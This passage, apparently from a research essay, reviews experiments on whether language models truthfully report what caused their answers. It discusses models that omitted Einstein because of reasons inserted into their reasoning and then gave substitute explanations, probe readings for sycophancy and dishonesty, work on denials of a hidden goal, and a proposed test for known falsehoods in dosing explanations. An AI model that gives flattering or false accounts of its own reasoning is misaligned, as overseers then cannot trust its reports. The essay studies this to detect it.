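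A state can drive a model's behaviour even when the model can't report it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a direction associated with pain into a model. The injection changed what the model did, a probe could detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But when the researchers simply asked about the state, the model reported it more often than in matched controls in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points. A hint could similarly change a model's answer in a way that is easy to decode but that the model can't report when it explains the answer.

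In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a cause for the model's answer into its reasoning text, so the model could report that cause largely without introspection. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's reasoning. The mild reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme one was that the model hated humans. After either one, the models usually omitted him, and the researchers asked them why.

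| Model | Acknowledged the mild reason | Acknowledged the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 1% |

Otherwise, the models typically gave respectable reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. These percentages are probably too low, because the judge accepted only replies that restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The 30,000 follow-up questions also seem to cover every run with an inserted reason, including runs where the model listed Einstein anyway and so had no omission to explain. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's figure for the mild reason to as much as 63%, but its figure for the extreme reason would stay below 10%.

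Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a lie about reasoning. Some replies described the inserted thought, so the model evidently still had access to it in those runs, and the model's usual answer shows that it would not have omitted Einstein without that thought. If a model also had access to the thought when it said that it had wanted a range of fields, it had access to written evidence against its own explanation. Even then, it may have interpreted the request for an explanation as a request to justify the list rather than to report what had happened.

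Hao and colleagues also measured how closely activations matched directions for several traits while the model gave its substitute explanations, but only in Qwen3-8B. The activations matched sycophancy best, at 0.56, compared with 0.41 for dishonesty. Each figure is the highest value for any of the list items. The main analysis includes no honest explanations for comparison, so the dishonesty direction might be just as active when a model explains itself truthfully.

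### Same explanation, different cause

A better experiment would keep the explanation the same and change what produced the answer. Researchers could train two versions of a model, one that takes the dose from the pharmacist's remark and one that calculates it from the patient's weight. They would collect cases in which both versions receive the same prompt, recommend 40 mg and write "I based this on the patient's weight." The remark is in both prompts, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the remark, and the dose is the same, so it can't succeed by detecting a wrong answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar pair of models to test denials of a hidden goal. The training should cover only the choice of dose. If it also taught the explanation, the model might write that sentence by reflex, a concern Cooney and colleagues had about trained lies.

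Deleting the remark would confirm the cause, because only the first version's recommendation should change. The researchers would then need to test whether that version represents the cause. They could ask it what it would have recommended if the pharmacist had expected 60 mg, and compare its forecast with what it recommends in that case. Its forecasts would have to be better than those of another model that reads the same transcript, since that model could also guess that models tend to follow hints.

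The last step would be to run a probe, trained on other kinds of falsehood, on the sentence about the patient's weight. If the probe flagged the sentence only in the version that had followed the remark, and stopped flagging it when that version's representation of the real cause was suppressed, the explanation would be a known falsehood. If the remark's influence were easy to decode but the model could not predict that influence and the probe did not flag the sentence, the explanation would be more like Claude's account of carrying the 1.
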